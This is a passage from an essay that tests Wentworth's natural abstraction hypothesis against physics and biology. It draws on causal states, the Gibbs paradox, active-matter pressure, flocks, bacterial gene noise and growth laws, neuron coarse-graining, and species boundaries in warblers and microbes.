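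Wentworth also makes a narrower prediction, that agents that are not fully general will use different selections from one discrete set of abstractions, not blends that vary continuously. *Abstractions are not Natural* reports a suggestion by Alex Altair, another alignment researcher, that would make this kind of claim easier to test. Small changes in an agent's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and large changes in its abstractions should require enormously different goals. Testing this would require measures of similarity between sets of goals and between sets of abstractions. The essay's author had not found any work that provided them.

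### Causal states

Shalizi and Moore give the most precise account of what the observer chooses and what the physics determines. The observer's measurements sort the system's microstates into cells. If the current measurement predicts future ones worse than the full record of measurements would, the observer has to divide the cells further, until the current cell alone predicts as well as any longer history.

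Shalizi and Moore's name for a group of histories that make the same predictions is a *causal state*. In symbols, two histories h and h′ belong to the same one if

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

Any other grouping that predicts equally well just divides the causal states into smaller pieces, apart from exceptions with zero probability.

For example, a lamp might flash green or red once a second, with the reds always coming in pairs. After a green flash or a completed pair of reds, the lamp is equally likely to flash green or to begin another pair. An observer who remembers only the last flash can say that a red is followed by another red three times out of four. An observer who counts the reds since the last green can predict the next flash more accurately, because it is certain to be red after an odd number of reds and equally likely to be red or green after an even number, including zero.

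The lamp's possible histories therefore fall into two causal states, odd and even, which take an average of 0.92 bits to specify. The observer chose to record colours but didn't choose to divide histories into odd and even, because that division follows from how the lamp works. An observer whose black-and-white camera cannot tell the two colours apart sees the same flash every second, and so has only one causal state and nothing to remember.

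The same method can add variables to the observer's list or remove them. A piece of iron's response to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it in the past, but an observer who also measures its present magnetization no longer needs that history. In some liquid crystals, by contrast, the rod-shaped molecules are the same at both ends, so recording which end points up does not help an observer make predictions. The interval between measurements matters too. Shalizi and Moore consider a litre of gas with a fixed temperature and number of molecules. If someone records its pressure and energy once a year, one reading does not help predict the next, and the gas has only one causal state.

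Riedel made a related criticism, that Wentworth had paid too little attention to whether the present values of a set of variables are enough to predict their later values. The density, velocity and temperature fields of a fluid have this property, and physicists often consider it the most important practical feature of these fields. Most variables lack it, because their future also depends on details they leave out.

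Shalizi and Moore regard some starting points as better than others. They measure the efficiency of a description by the share of its information that helps to predict its own future. The energy of their cubic centimetre of argon has an efficiency of 87 percent over a millisecond, while the complete microstate has only 50 percent after a nanosecond and essentially zero after a millisecond. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarse description *emerges* from a finer one if it is more efficient.

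This gives a reason, independent of human interests, to prefer energy to molecular positions. It still doesn't select a single level of description, and Shalizi and Moore write that "Nature has no preferred questions."

They also cannot explain why some macrovariables work for so many different systems, and as far as they know, nobody else can either. Temperature is useful for describing almost any system, while the direction in which a liquid crystal's molecules line up is useful for little besides liquid crystals. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use their theory to support the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a concept such as "tree" is valuable mainly for what people can infer from it about trees they have not yet seen.

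### Two kinds of argon

The observer's starting point also depends on what they can control. In *The Gibbs Paradox*, Jaynes (1992) imagines two kinds of argon, A1 and A2, which are identical except that only A2 can dissolve in a rare element called Whifnium. Nobody has discovered Whifnium yet, so nobody can tell the two kinds apart.

Suppose a wall divides a box, with half a mole of A1 on the left and half a mole of A2 on the right. Someone removes the wall and the gases mix, but today's chemists can't detect any change. The temperature, pressure and energy stay the same, and as far as the chemists can tell, putting the wall back restores the original macrostate. The chemists correctly predict all their measurements by assuming that the entropy has not changed.

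Later chemists, who have Whifnium, can prepare and separate the two kinds. For them, the mixed gas is in a different macrostate from the unmixed one, and its entropy is higher by

ΔS = nR ln 2 ≈ 5.8 joules per kelvin

where n is the total of one mole and R is the gas constant. They can use this difference to do work. A2 passes freely through a piston made of Whifnium, but A1 doesn't, so A1 expands and pushes the piston. A second piston, made of an element that lets through only A1, extracts the same amount of work from A2. At room temperature the two pistons together deliver about 1.7 kilojoules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight more than 170 metres.

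A chemist who didn't know about the two kinds of argon would see heat from the surroundings turn entirely into work while the argon apparently stayed the same, in violation of the second law of thermodynamics. Jaynes adds that someone who knew of two varieties of A2 could fool the later chemists in turn. He concludes that the second law holds only for changes people can reliably produce with the macrovariables they have chosen. The discovery of isotopes confused textbook writers in much the same way.

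Jaynes called entropy "anthropomorphic", and Shalizi and Moore object to his view that it measures a person's ignorance. They say that, taken literally, this would mean an ice cube melts when someone becomes sufficiently ignorant of it. The argon example doesn't have this absurd consequence, because inserting a Whifnium piston affects the gas but merely knowing about Whifnium doesn't. *Classical and Quantum Mechanics via Lie algebras* (2008) similarly notes that the two descriptions differ observably only if people know of processes that affect the two kinds of particle differently. *The Gibbs Paradox* (2018), a later paper with the same title as Jaynes's, says that whether mixing increases entropy depends on which other processes are considered, as well as on the mixing itself.

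Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, argue that such examples show that thermodynamics is relative to an agent's resources, not to human beings. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, defend a similar position. This seems the best reading of Jaynes's example. A human and an alien with the same pistons could extract the same work, and if they used the same macrovariables, they would calculate the same change in entropy.

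The later chemists can also ignore Whifnium and go back to the old macrostates, which still correctly predict every measurement that doesn't involve it. They can work out the old description from the new one, but not the new one from the old. A mind with better instruments could likewise recover a human summary of a gas, although it might have little reason to use it.

### Does physics alone settle the matter?

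In February 2026 Margot Stakenborg, whose background is in physics, chemistry and the philosophy of physics, argued that physics doesn't determine the right abstractions even for an ideal gas. She says that several well-known difficulties in deriving thermodynamics from the motion of particles each involve a choice or assumption that doesn't follow from the physics of the particles.

Her most direct argument is about how entropy is defined. In classical physics, positions and momenta vary continuously, so a physicist must divide the possible values into cells before counting microstates. The laws of motion don't determine how large the cells should be, and different sizes give different entropies.

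This is correct but makes little difference for the gas. If a physicist makes the cells for each molecule eight times larger, the entropy of every macrostate of N molecules falls by the same amount, Nk ln 8. The entropy differences between macrostates stay the same, and so does the amount of work anyone can extract. Quantum mechanics also provides a natural size for the cells. Jaynes's argon is much better evidence for Stakenborg's conclusion, because there the choice of macrovariables changes the extractable work by 1.7 kilojoules.

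Stakenborg also points out that entropy grows only in a coarse-grained description, since the entropy of the exact probability distribution never changes. But Wentworth's summary of a gas uses its energy, which is conserved in an isolated gas no matter how anyone groups the microstates.

Stakenborg also argues that the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. To explain why entropy increases towards the future, many physicists and philosophers also assume that the universe began in a state of extremely low entropy. Shalizi and Moore add the assumption that the world's initial conditions were in some sense typical. Stakenborg is right that the laws of motion alone are not enough. But these assumptions are about the history of the universe, which is the same for every observer in it, so they give different minds no reason to use different abstractions.

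Stakenborg also argues that temperature corresponds to no single microscopic property. In an ideal gas it is proportional to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a box of light also has a temperature and contains no molecules. Natural latents can accommodate this because their definition refers only to what the parts of a system share, not to what the parts are made of. The variables needed to summarize the system also differ for the box of light. Its walls constantly absorb and emit photons, so the number of photons is not conserved, and energy and volume are enough to summarize the light.

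Stakenborg's argument about observation is stronger. Any measurement requires a physical interaction at some scale, and people decide which instruments to build and what to record with them. An observer who interacted with the world in a very different way would start from different measurements, and Shalizi and Moore's method would generally produce different causal states from them. Stakenborg expects minds to converge when they learn from similar data at similar scales, but she doubts that this is evidence of a single set of concepts that every capable mind would find.

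Wentworth could reply that capable minds build new instruments. This would reduce the differences between observers, but nobody has shown by how much. Soto suggested redefining a natural abstraction as a property that is a good summary for most observers on average. This requires deciding how much weight to give each possible observer, which he expected to be difficult. He also thought the average would not be much use if observers' best summaries differed greatly.

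## Do driven and living systems have summaries of the same kind?

The gas and the magnet are at equilibrium or close to it. No energy flows through them, and they stay much the same if left alone. A living cell, by contrast, lasts only as long as food comes in and heat and waste go out. Fava (2026), in *Boundary and bulk perturbations in vectorial active matter*, notes that matter and energy constantly flow through most natural systems, as they do through the cell.

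### What equilibrium provides

At equilibrium, every change happens as often as its reverse. The probability of a state then follows the Boltzmann distribution,

P(state) ∝ exp(−E/kT)

where E is the state's energy. The Ising model's rule for patterns of spins is an example. Calvert and Randall (2025), in *Correlation thresholds in the steady states of particle systems and spin glasses*, explain that the formula is powerful because energy is a local property. A physicist can calculate it from the state itself, without following the system to distant states and back.

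In driven systems in general, no local property determines how likely one state is relative to another. Suppose a particle hops between three sites in a ring, numbered clockwise, and a source of energy makes the rate of each clockwise hop twice that of its reverse. The sites are alike, so the particle spends a third of its time at each. If the passage between sites 3 and 1 is then blocked, the particle can no longer circulate, and it comes to spend one seventh of its time at site 1, two sevenths at site 2 and four sevenths at site 3. Site 2 is now twice as likely as site 1, although the hop rates between them haven't changed. At equilibrium, blocking one passage in the ring wouldn't change the relative odds of sites 1 and 2, because the hops between each pair of sites balance separately.

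Calvert and Randall study a partial substitute for energy, the rate at which a system exits a state. In swarms of small robots, a closely related measure predicts fairly well how much time the swarm spends in each configuration. But in a model of two particles moving around a large ring, the correlation between a state's exit rate and its rarity is about 0.97 for some values of one parameter and about −0.97 for others. So an observer would need to know a lot about a system before relying on exit rates.

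Local interactions still help if the observer has a record of the past. *Statistical Mechanics of Entropy Production* argues that the full history of a driven system may have a simple local description even where a snapshot does not. Unlike in a magnet at equilibrium, the present state of the region between two distant parts of a driven system may not account for all the correlation between them, so the observer may need to know what happened there earlier. History matters in a different way for glasses, which form when a liquid cools quickly. Fava describes them as trapped among a vast number of possible arrangements for much longer than any experiment lasts.

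### Pressure that depends on the wall

Active matter consists of things that propel themselves, such as crawling cells, swimming bacteria and birds. It is a good test case because some models of it are simple enough to solve exactly. In *Pressure is not a state function for generic active fluids* (2014), Solon, Fily and colleagues asked whether an active fluid has an equation of state, a formula like P = NkT/V that gives pressure from properties of the fluid alone.

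For self-propelled spheres that don't interact, it does. The pressure is proportional to the density, as in an ideal gas, and the stiffness of the wall makes no difference. For elongated particles, it does matter. A particle that swims into a wall at an angle turns until it lies parallel to the wall, and then it stops pushing. A stiffer wall turns it faster. Solon and colleagues' approximate formula for ellipses gives

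P/P₀ = (1 − e⁻ˢ)/s

where P₀ is the pressure that spheres with the same density and speed would exert, and s is proportional to the stiffness of the wall. If s = 1 the pressure is 63 percent of P₀, and if the wall is four times as stiff it is only 25 percent. Water molecules aren't spherical either, but at equilibrium their shape doesn't make the pressure depend on the wall.

Solon and colleagues also simulated a box with a movable partition that was four times as stiff on its right side as on its left. The partition stayed in the middle with spheres, but with ellipses it moved to the right and compressed the fluid there. By their formula, it should stop when the right side is about 2.6 times as dense as the left. Particles that align with their neighbours, or slow down in crowds, also have no equation of state. *Pressure in active matter* (2025), a review, still finds that one may hold for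 simple, dilute particles without such turning forces, but not for more complex particles. For particles on a line, *Sedimentation equilibrium as a probe of the pressure equation of state* (Choi, Schiltz-Rouse and colleagues, 2025) does recover one from the way their density changes with height.

A short summary is still possible here. The formula for ellipses needs only a handful of numbers, and an engineer who knows the stiffness of the wall can predict the pressure. But the summary must now describe the wall as well as the fluid, because two observers with different containers would record different pressures for the same fluid.

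Irregular walls are more troublesome. *Disordered boundaries destroy bulk phase separation in scalar active matter* (2021) shows that they create correlations in density that extend deep into an active fluid. The wall, rather than the interactions between particles, then controls the fluid's large-scale behaviour. Describing an irregular wall can take many numbers, so the summary could become long. Fava finds a similar long-range effect in flocks between two hard walls, where the layer each wall disturbs grows with the size of the system.

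### Flocks

In 1995 Tamás Vicsek and colleagues published a simple model of a flock in which each particle moves at constant speed and repeatedly turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, with some random error. The same year, John Toner and Yuhai Tu proposed equations that describe a large flock with only two fields, the density and the average velocity at each place. They wrote down the simplest terms that the symmetries of a flock allow, as *Deciphering long-range order in active matter* (2023) explains, rather than deriving the equations from the behaviour of individual birds.

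Density is on the list for the same reason as in a gas, because birds don't appear or vanish in flight. Velocity needs another explanation, because the birds push against the air, which the equations leave out, so the flock's momentum is not conserved. *The inconvenient truth about flocks* (Chen, Jentsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how the direction of flight can persist anyway. If the birds in one region become unusually well or badly aligned, the degree of alignment returns to normal at a fixed rate, and an observer can soon ignore the disturbance. But no direction is favoured, so if the whole flock turns, it has no tendency to turn back. A gentle turn across a wide region is nearly the same as a turn of the whole flock, so it fades slowly, and more slowly the wider the region.

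Chen and colleagues also consider "Malthusian" flocks, in which births and deaths quickly restore the normal density. The summary then no longer needs density, and its only field is the direction of motion at each place. It is not based on any conserved quantity.

Identifying which variables belong in the summary has been much easier than working out how they behave. The original theory predicted that variations in heading shrink with distance y across the flock as y^(−1/5), and that distances along the flock scale as y^(3/5). Chen and colleagues prove that in Malthusian flocks the first exponent must equal the second minus one. An exponent of 3/5 would therefore require the other to be −2/5, so the two predictions cannot both be right. For flocks with a fixed number of members, they show that no exact relation of this kind is available, and the evidence that such flocks keep a common heading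 over any distance comes from simulations. Living flocks give the theory some support. *Self-organized vortex phases and hydrodynamic interactions in Bos taurus sperm cells* (2023) found that in dense groups of swimming bull sperm, correlations in direction fade much faster along the line of motion than across it, in qualitative agreement with Toner and Tu.

### When one molecule matters

The movements of individual birds mostly average out in a flock, but inside a cell, a single molecule can have an effect that lasts for hours. The best-studied example is how the bacterium *Escherichia coli* switches from eating glucose to eating lactose.

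To use lactose, the cell needs one protein to bring it in and another, LacZ, to break it down. While the cell lives on glucose, a repressor protein sits on the DNA and blocks the genes for both. LacZ also turns some lactose into a substance that disables the repressor, so a cell with a little of both proteins can start a feedback loop that produces thousands more. If a cell has neither protein, it can't detect lactose and has to wait until the repressor happens to fall off the DNA for long enough to make some.

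Julou, Zweifel and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulations of sensorless bacteria drive fitness in fluctuating environments*, followed 1,633 cells through this switch. About 30 percent began making the proteins within 50 minutes, and the rest took between one and three hours. Each cell resumed growing at almost the same time as it began making the proteins. To find out how much protein a fast start requires, Julou and colleagues grew cells on lactose so that they accumulated LacZ, then moved them to glucose, where the amount per cell halved at each division. Nearly all the cells that still had ten molecules restarted quickly when lactose returned. Cells with one or none did no better than cells that had never been exposed to lactose. The effect of the earlier exposure took about 16 divisions to disappear.

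Other molecules in this system are scarce too. A cell has only about 5 to 10 copies of the repressor, according to *Transcriptional Infidelity Promotes Heritable Phenotypic Change in a Bistable Gene Network*. With a small amount of an artificial inducer present, a brief shortage of repressor can switch the genes on, and the cell's descendants inherit the active state. A DNA mutation can switch them on permanently.

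Chaos also amplifies molecular details in a gas, but the result is just another arrangement of molecules with the same temperature. The bacterium's feedback loop turns one detail into a difference visible under a microscope, since one cell grows while its neighbour does not. Afterwards the cell contains thousands of copies of LacZ, so the outcome is easy to read from almost any part of it. Amplification can therefore create a good summary of the present state while making that state much harder to forecast from an earlier one.

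In *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell*, Elowitz, Levine and colleagues (2002) measured the randomness in a gene's output. They put two genes for fluorescent proteins, one cyan and one yellow, into the chromosome of *E. coli*. The genes had identical control sequences and lay equally far from the point where the cell starts copying its chromosome. Anything that affects the whole cell, such as a shortage of the enzymes that read genes, should brighten or dim both colours together. Random events at a single gene should make the colours differ within one cell. The researchers called the shared variation extrinsic noise and the difference between the colours intrinsic noise, and expressed both as a percentage of average brightness.

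| Bacteria | Relative brightness | Intrinsic noise | Extrinsic noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain without repressor | 1 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Wild-type strain, genes repressed | 0.03 | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Same wild-type strain, repressor disabled | 1 | 6.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |

(The total is smaller than the sum because the squares of the two kinds of noise add up, as for independent errors.)

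The two colours typically differed by about 25 percent in a cell where the genes were mostly off, even though the genes had the same controls and surroundings. By comparison, the number of molecules in a cubic millimetre of air varies by less than one part in a hundred million. Intrinsic noise fell as the genes became more active, roughly as expected if random events average out over more molecules. The same averaging makes a gas predictable, but a cell often has too few copies of a molecule for it to work.

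How much this matters depends on the question. Predicting when a given cell will start growing on lactose may require knowing about one molecule in it, while predicting when a flask of bacteria will start growing mainly requires knowing the fraction of cells that have no LacZ. Julou and colleagues show that this fraction depends sensitively on what the bacteria were growing on before, so the flask's history still matters, but the fraction captures most of its effect.

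### Growth laws

Bacteria also have summaries that look much more like laws of physics. In 1958 Moselio Schaechter, Ole Maaløe and Niels Ole Kjeldgaard noticed that the ratio of RNA to protein in bacteria depended on how fast they were growing, whatever they were growing on. Most of a bacterium's RNA is in its ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins. Scott, Gunderson and colleagues (2010), in *Interdependence of Cell Growth and Gene Expression*, turned such observations into a quantitative theory. When food quality varies, the share φ of a cell's protein that is in ribosomes rises in a straight line with the growth rate g:

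φ = φ₀ + g/k

Here k reflects how fast ribosomes work, and φ₀ is the line's value at zero growth. The line slopes upward because a cell can't grow faster than its ribosomes make protein, so doubling the growth rate requires roughly twice as many working ribosomes. The theory also correctly predicts how much growth slows when researchers force a cell to make a useless protein, which leaves less room for useful ones. These predictions don't require knowing the details of the cell's regulatory network.

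The only constraint resembling a conservation law here is that the shares of different proteins must add up to 100 percent. That doesn't explain why the ribosomal share suits the cell's food supply. Scott, Klumpp and colleagues (2014), in *Emergence of robust growth laws from optimal regulation of ribosome synthesis*, attribute this to regulation. When amino acids, the building blocks of protein, are plentiful, the cell makes more ribosomes, which use them up. This feedback moves the cell towards the fastest growth its food allows. Budding yeast, a very distant relative of bacteria, follows a similar law. *Principles of cellular resource allocation revealed by condition-dependent proteome profiling* reports that the ribosomal share of yeast protein rises from about 8 percent in the slowest-growing cells to about 30 percent in fast-growing ones.

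Noise in individual genes doesn't spoil the law because ribosomes are abundant and researchers measure them in cultures of many millions of cells. But growth rate alone doesn't always predict how many ribosomes a cell has. If an antibiotic slows the ribosomes, the cell makes more of them, and the line slopes the other way. Two cultures can therefore grow equally slowly, one with few ribosomes because its food is poor and the other with many because of the drug. *Bridging energy and proteome allocation models allows prediction of the resource cost* adds that at very slow growth, cells have more ribosomes than the straight line predicts.

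The laws also assume steady growth, which bacteria rarely maintain for long. Narla, Hwa and Murugan (2025), in *Dynamic coexistence driven by physiological transitions in microbial communities*, point out that growing microbes often change their surroundings enough to push themselves into stressed states where they stop growing. Their model of such communities has to track these states as well.

### A thousand neurons

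A brain has no obvious grid for renormalization, since a neuron may connect to distant cells and not to its neighbours. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, therefore grouped neurons by correlation instead of distance. They recorded more than 1,000 cells in a mouse's hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. They paired each neuron with the one whose activity most resembled its own, added the two signals, and rescaled the result so that the average nonzero signal was one. They then paired the pairs in the same way and kept repeating the procedure.

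If the neurons were independent, their fluctuations would cancel and the sums would soon follow a bell curve. Instead, the distribution seemed to settle into a different fixed shape. Several other quantities, including some that describe how activity changes over time, followed power laws as the groups grew about a hundredfold. A magnet behaves this way at its critical point, and Meshulam and colleagues suggest that a fixed point of renormalization describes the network.

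The result is promising but preliminary. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons*, claims only hints in its title, and a hundredfold range is short for establishing a power law. Inputs that many neurons share, such as the mouse's location, might produce a similar pattern without a critical point. Even if the interpretation is right, it offers only limited support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because distant blocks of a magnet at its critical point have no accurate natural latent. A brain in a similar condition could have simple statistics at every scale and still lack a short summary of what it is doing at a given moment.

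### Ecosystems that are simple for one question

A wastewater plant may contain more than 1,000 kinds of microbe, yet engineers can explain how much methane it produces with models that sort them into four groups by what they consume and produce. Jacob Moran and Mikhail Tikhonov built a model to find out when such grouping works. In the model, microbes compete for resources, and each strain has a set of traits that affect one another. The coarse description groups strains that share certain traits and ignores their other differences. Moran and Tikhonov test this description by checking whether the ignored differences change the outcome of a chosen experiment.

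Whether a coarse description of a living system works depends on the property being predicted and on the system's surroundings. Tikhonov says in *When more complex is simpler* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2022) that the same ecosystem can be easy to coarse-grain for one property, while another property may require all the details. In a summary of a talk on the model, Moran gives two conditions for predicting from a coarse description: the community where the prediction is tested must be highly diverse, and its diversity must have arisen in a similar environment. Two strains alone in a laboratory dish may therefore be harder to predict from a coarse description than the same strains in the soil they came from.

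In *Emergent predictability in microbial ecosystems*, Moran and Tikhonov (2024) then looked for this effect in data from two published experiments. In the larger dataset, researchers had assembled communities from a library of 25 gut microbes and measured four substances the communities produced. Moran and Tikhonov searched for ways to group the strains so that the groups' total abundances best predicted each substance. They measured a grouping's complexity by how many bits it reveals about a strain's identity. For example, dividing 25 strains into groups of 5 and 20 reveals 0.72 bits, whereas naming the exact strain reveals 4.6.

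In communities with many strains, a simple grouping of strains explained 85 percent of the variation in butyrate, a fatty acid, while the best grouping of similar complexity explained only 49 percent in communities with few strains. Four of the five properties in the two experiments showed strong evidence of the same trend. Averaging over large numbers doesn't fully explain the trend, because Moran and Tikhonov measured the share of the remaining variation that a grouping could explain. Two standard models of ecosystems didn't reproduce the trend, so we don't yet know how general it is.

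A coarse model can also describe most of a system's behaviour well but fail at an important boundary. *Nutrient limitation drives Turing instabilities in cross-feeding microbial communities* (2026) replaces a community of microbes that feed on one another's waste with one effective strain and one shared resource. The coarse model's predictions agree well with simulations of the full community, but it consistently underestimates how much energy the community needs to survive. It therefore predicts survival in some conditions where the full community dies out.

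### What can replace conservation?

Of the five steps in the physical argument, the loss of detail (step 2) fails most clearly in living things, because cells store and amplify certain molecular details. Local interaction (step 1) still holds, although a wall can affect the system at a much greater distance than in a gas. A few quantities often survive (step 3), but the reasons have to be found case by case. Bajić, van Oort and colleagues (2025), in *Structuring complexity by mapping the possible in microbial ecosystems*, likewise explain the reproducible behaviour of microbial communities by physical, physiological and evolutionary constraints.

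Symmetry is the closest replacement for conservation. Any observer who studies a large flock with no preferred direction has reason to track its heading, whether its members are birds or sperm. Regulation is easier to disrupt than conservation. A dose of antibiotic can change the relation between a bacterium's growth and its ribosomes, whereas nobody can switch off the conservation of energy in a sealed box. Yeast and bacteria follow similar growth laws, which suggests that evolution favours this kind of regulation widely, at least among cells that compete by growing fast.

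Selection seems to support a summary only under conditions like those in which it acted. If Moran and Tikhonov's model is right, a scientist studying microbes two at a time in the laboratory would need details that a scientist studying them in the soil could ignore. The two scientists could therefore group the same strains differently, even if both were capable.

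## Are species, organisms and genes natural groupings?

Wentworth's biological example of a natural abstraction is the typical DNA sequence of a tree species. Someone who sequences one oak can predict most of the DNA of another oak a thousand kilometres away. If a disaster destroyed everything on Earth except one oak, most of its sequence would no longer help predict anything elsewhere. The sequence would still be redundant on a smaller scale, because nearly every cell in the tree carries a copy and the copies last for years.

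The redundancy of a DNA sequence comes from accurate copying and common descent. No law of physics conserves the sequence, and a fire can destroy every copy. *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness* (Conrad, Brink and colleagues, 2024) cites a mutation rate of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per DNA letter per generation. At that rate, a given letter has a 99.96 percent chance of staying unchanged for a million generations, or roughly 3,000 to 10,000 years for a gut bacterium. By comparison, the slow bit in the chain of shells had almost vanished after 1,000 steps.

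Two oaks share a DNA sequence even if neither has ever affected the other, because both inherited it from a common ancestor. The information still travelled by local steps, from parent to offspring. In Wentworth's example of the strings, the copying errors cancelled in the average, but a tree passes its mutations on to its descendants, so close relatives share changes that distant ones lack. This produces nested groups, from families, populations, species and genera up to all living things, and the members of each group share some DNA.

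Common descent therefore explains why living things contain so much redundant information, but it doesn't make species special among these levels. Species would be special only if there were gaps of the kind the natural abstraction hypothesis assumes, with many pairs of organisms that are very similar, many that are very different, and few in between.

A genome is also a long summary. Wentworth and Lorell put the typical dog genome at about 1.2 gigabytes, far more than anyone could remember. People also had a concept of dogs for thousands of years before anyone could read DNA. Wentworth and Lorell think people can organize their knowledge around such a summary without knowing what it contains, by treating individual dogs as nearly independent examples of one general type. They say it is still an open research question why this is useful.

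### A ring of warblers

Biologists define species in several ways. The interbreeding definition, which the ornithologist Ernst Mayr made famous, says that a species is a set of populations that breed with one another and not with outsiders. Ancestry definitions treat a species as a branch of the family tree with a separate history, and ecological definitions treat it as a lineage with its own niche. These definitions usually pick out the same species among the birds in a single wood, but not among greenish warblers, small songbirds that breed in a ring of populations around the Tibetan Plateau.

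Irwin, Bensch and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution and Dispersal of Large Haploblocks in a Superspecies*, compared 257 of these birds at about a million positions in the genome. In central Siberia, a western and an eastern form live side by side and hardly ever interbreed. Irwin and colleagues found only one recent hybrid among 93 birds from that area. But neighbouring populations further south do interbreed, and they connect the two forms through the Himalaya and China.

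The interbreeding definition gives two species in Siberia but no clear place to divide them anywhere else. The difficulty is logical as well as practical, because population A can breed with B, and B with C, without A breeding with C. Interbreeding therefore cannot sort every population into separate groups.

Grouping the birds by ancestry gives different results for different pieces of DNA. Mitochondrial DNA, which birds inherit from their mothers, has one deep division in Siberia and another in the southwest, within a subspecies whose members interbreed. One long stretch of chromosome 4A links some birds in the western Himalaya with the eastern form on the far side of the ring. Grouping by ecology alone might give one species, since Irwin and colleagues describe the whole complex as a superspecies, a term for related forms that live in different places but are ecologically similar.

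However, the ring is not a smooth genetic gradient. *A Spatial Framework for Understanding Population Structure and Admixture* describes a dispute over whether genes have ever flowed around it without interruption, and some researchers call it a "broken" ring. Much of the genetic change in the southwest happens within about 200 kilometres along the Chenab River.

Natural latents give a local answer to this question. Irwin and colleagues identified long blocks of DNA that birds inherit nearly intact, and worked out which versions each bird carried on 12 chromosomes. The western Siberian birds had only western versions, while the eastern birds had mostly eastern ones, with about 4 percent western copies on a typical chromosome.

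Suppose an observer in Siberia catches a bird that is equally likely to be the western or the eastern form. At those frequencies, a copy of one block gives about 0.76 bits of information about a copy of another. Once the observer knows the bird's form, the blocks should be nearly independent, because different eastern birds tend to carry the western versions on different chromosomes. Seeing a single copy of one block also leaves only about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the form. Whether the bird is western or eastern is therefore a good approximate natural latent over the blocks.

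In the western Himalaya, many generations of interbreeding have left birds with many different mixtures of northern and southern versions. A bird's overall mixture may make its blocks nearly independent, but it can't be inferred from a single block. The mixture then satisfies mediation but not redundancy, so there is no comparable latent.

### The gap between microbial genomes

Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so the interbreeding definition of a species doesn't directly apply to them. Microbiologists often compare whole genomes instead, using average nucleotide identity, the percentage of matching DNA letters in the genes two genomes share. *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries* (Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues, 2018) reports about 8 billion comparisons among some 90,000 microbial genomes. Only 0.21 percent of the comparisons fell between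 83 and 95 percent identity. The rest were either above 95 percent, as is typical within a species, or below 83 percent.

The gap also matched the names microbiologists already used. Of the pairs with the same species name, 98.5 percent were at least 95 percent identical. Of the pairs that were at least 95 percent identical, 93.1 percent had the same name. Most of the exceptions involved *E. coli* and *Shigella*, which have very similar genomes but different names.

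Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, replied that biased sampling could produce this pattern. Researchers repeatedly sequence medically important bacteria, which fills databases with near-duplicates. Murray and colleagues simulated 3,000 microbes on a family tree that branched at a constant rate, with no species boundaries. Only 0.11 percent of the comparisons fell between 83 and 95 percent identity, because most pairs in any large family tree are distant relatives. When they gave 30 of the 3,000 microbes two very close relatives each, a second peak appeared at high identity.

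So the 0.21 percent figure alone is not evidence of a gap. Murray and colleagues also tested the 95 percent rule on 3,000 genomes chosen for their diversity, comparing each with its closest match in a larger database. The share of same-species pairs that met the threshold fell to 73.4 percent, and the share of pairs above the threshold that had the same species name fell to 83.3 percent.

They then took two genomes from each of 397 well-studied species. The second peak appeared when they chose the pairs at random but flattened when they chose the least similar pair in each species. The second result is less convincing, because choosing the least similar pair favours mislabelled and contaminated genomes. In a published reply, Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) say that such genomes are common enough in the database to affect the results.

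Their better argument comes from DNA that researchers collect from seawater, soil or the gut without growing the microbes first. When they match these fragments to a reference genome, most are either more than 95 percent identical to it or much less similar. Fragments in between are usually much rarer. A preference for sequencing disease-causing bacteria can't explain this gap. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* reports similar gaps for lake bacteria even across combined samples from different continents, although earlier work on marine microbes had suggested a more continuous pattern at global scales.

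The gap falls in different places for different microbes. Zhao, Pachiadaki and colleagues sequenced 105 single cells of SAR11, an extremely common group of ocean bacteria that had seemed to lack clear species, and found a gap between 86 and 91 percent identity (*Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage*, 2025). In *Bacillus anthracis*, the cause of anthrax, genomes are typically more than 99 percent identical. Rodriguez-R and colleagues point out that humans and chimpanzees are about 98.5 percent identical, so a universal 95 percent rule would make them one species.

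Conrad and colleagues offer an explanation for the gaps. Bacteria sometimes replace a stretch of their own DNA with the matching stretch from another cell, which makes the two genomes more alike. Suppose two genomes of 3 million letters differ by 3 percent, and a tenth of their DNA has recently become identical through exchange. The exchange removed about 0.03 × 300,000 = 9,000 differences. If the exchanged DNA has since accumulated differences in 0.1 percent of its letters, mutation has probably added about 3,000 differences across the whole genome in the same time, a third as many as exchange removed.

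In the salt-loving bacterium *Salinibacter ruber*, Conrad and colleagues found ratios of around 3 to 5 for several pairs of genomes. Members of the same group also rose and fell in abundance together, which suggests that they share an ecological niche. Zhao and colleagues think SAR11 exchanges DNA between less similar cells because it has lost some repair genes, which would help explain why its gap is lower.

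This is good evidence that many microbes fall into discrete groups, but it doesn't settle which groups are species, because there is more than one gap. In most of the 330 bacterial species it studied, Konstantinos Konstantinidis's group, which includes Conrad, also found few pairs of genomes that were between 99.2 and 99.8 percent identical. Two minds could agree that both gaps exist and still base their everyday concepts on different ones.

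### Local names for birds

If biological groups are discrete, people who have never met should classify organisms in similar ways. In the late 1920s, Mayr collected birds in New Guinea with the help of local hunters. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled finding 137 species at his first collecting site. The hunters had 136 names for them, using one name for two species of small green warbler. Mayr suspected that an older man could have told those two apart.

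Later researchers made similar comparisons. *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds*, by the philosopher David Ludwig, cites Jared Diamond's work among the Fore, also in New Guinea, where 85 percent of 110 local bird categories corresponded exactly to scientific ones. Chance can't explain that much agreement, and the Fore hadn't learned their categories from zoologists.

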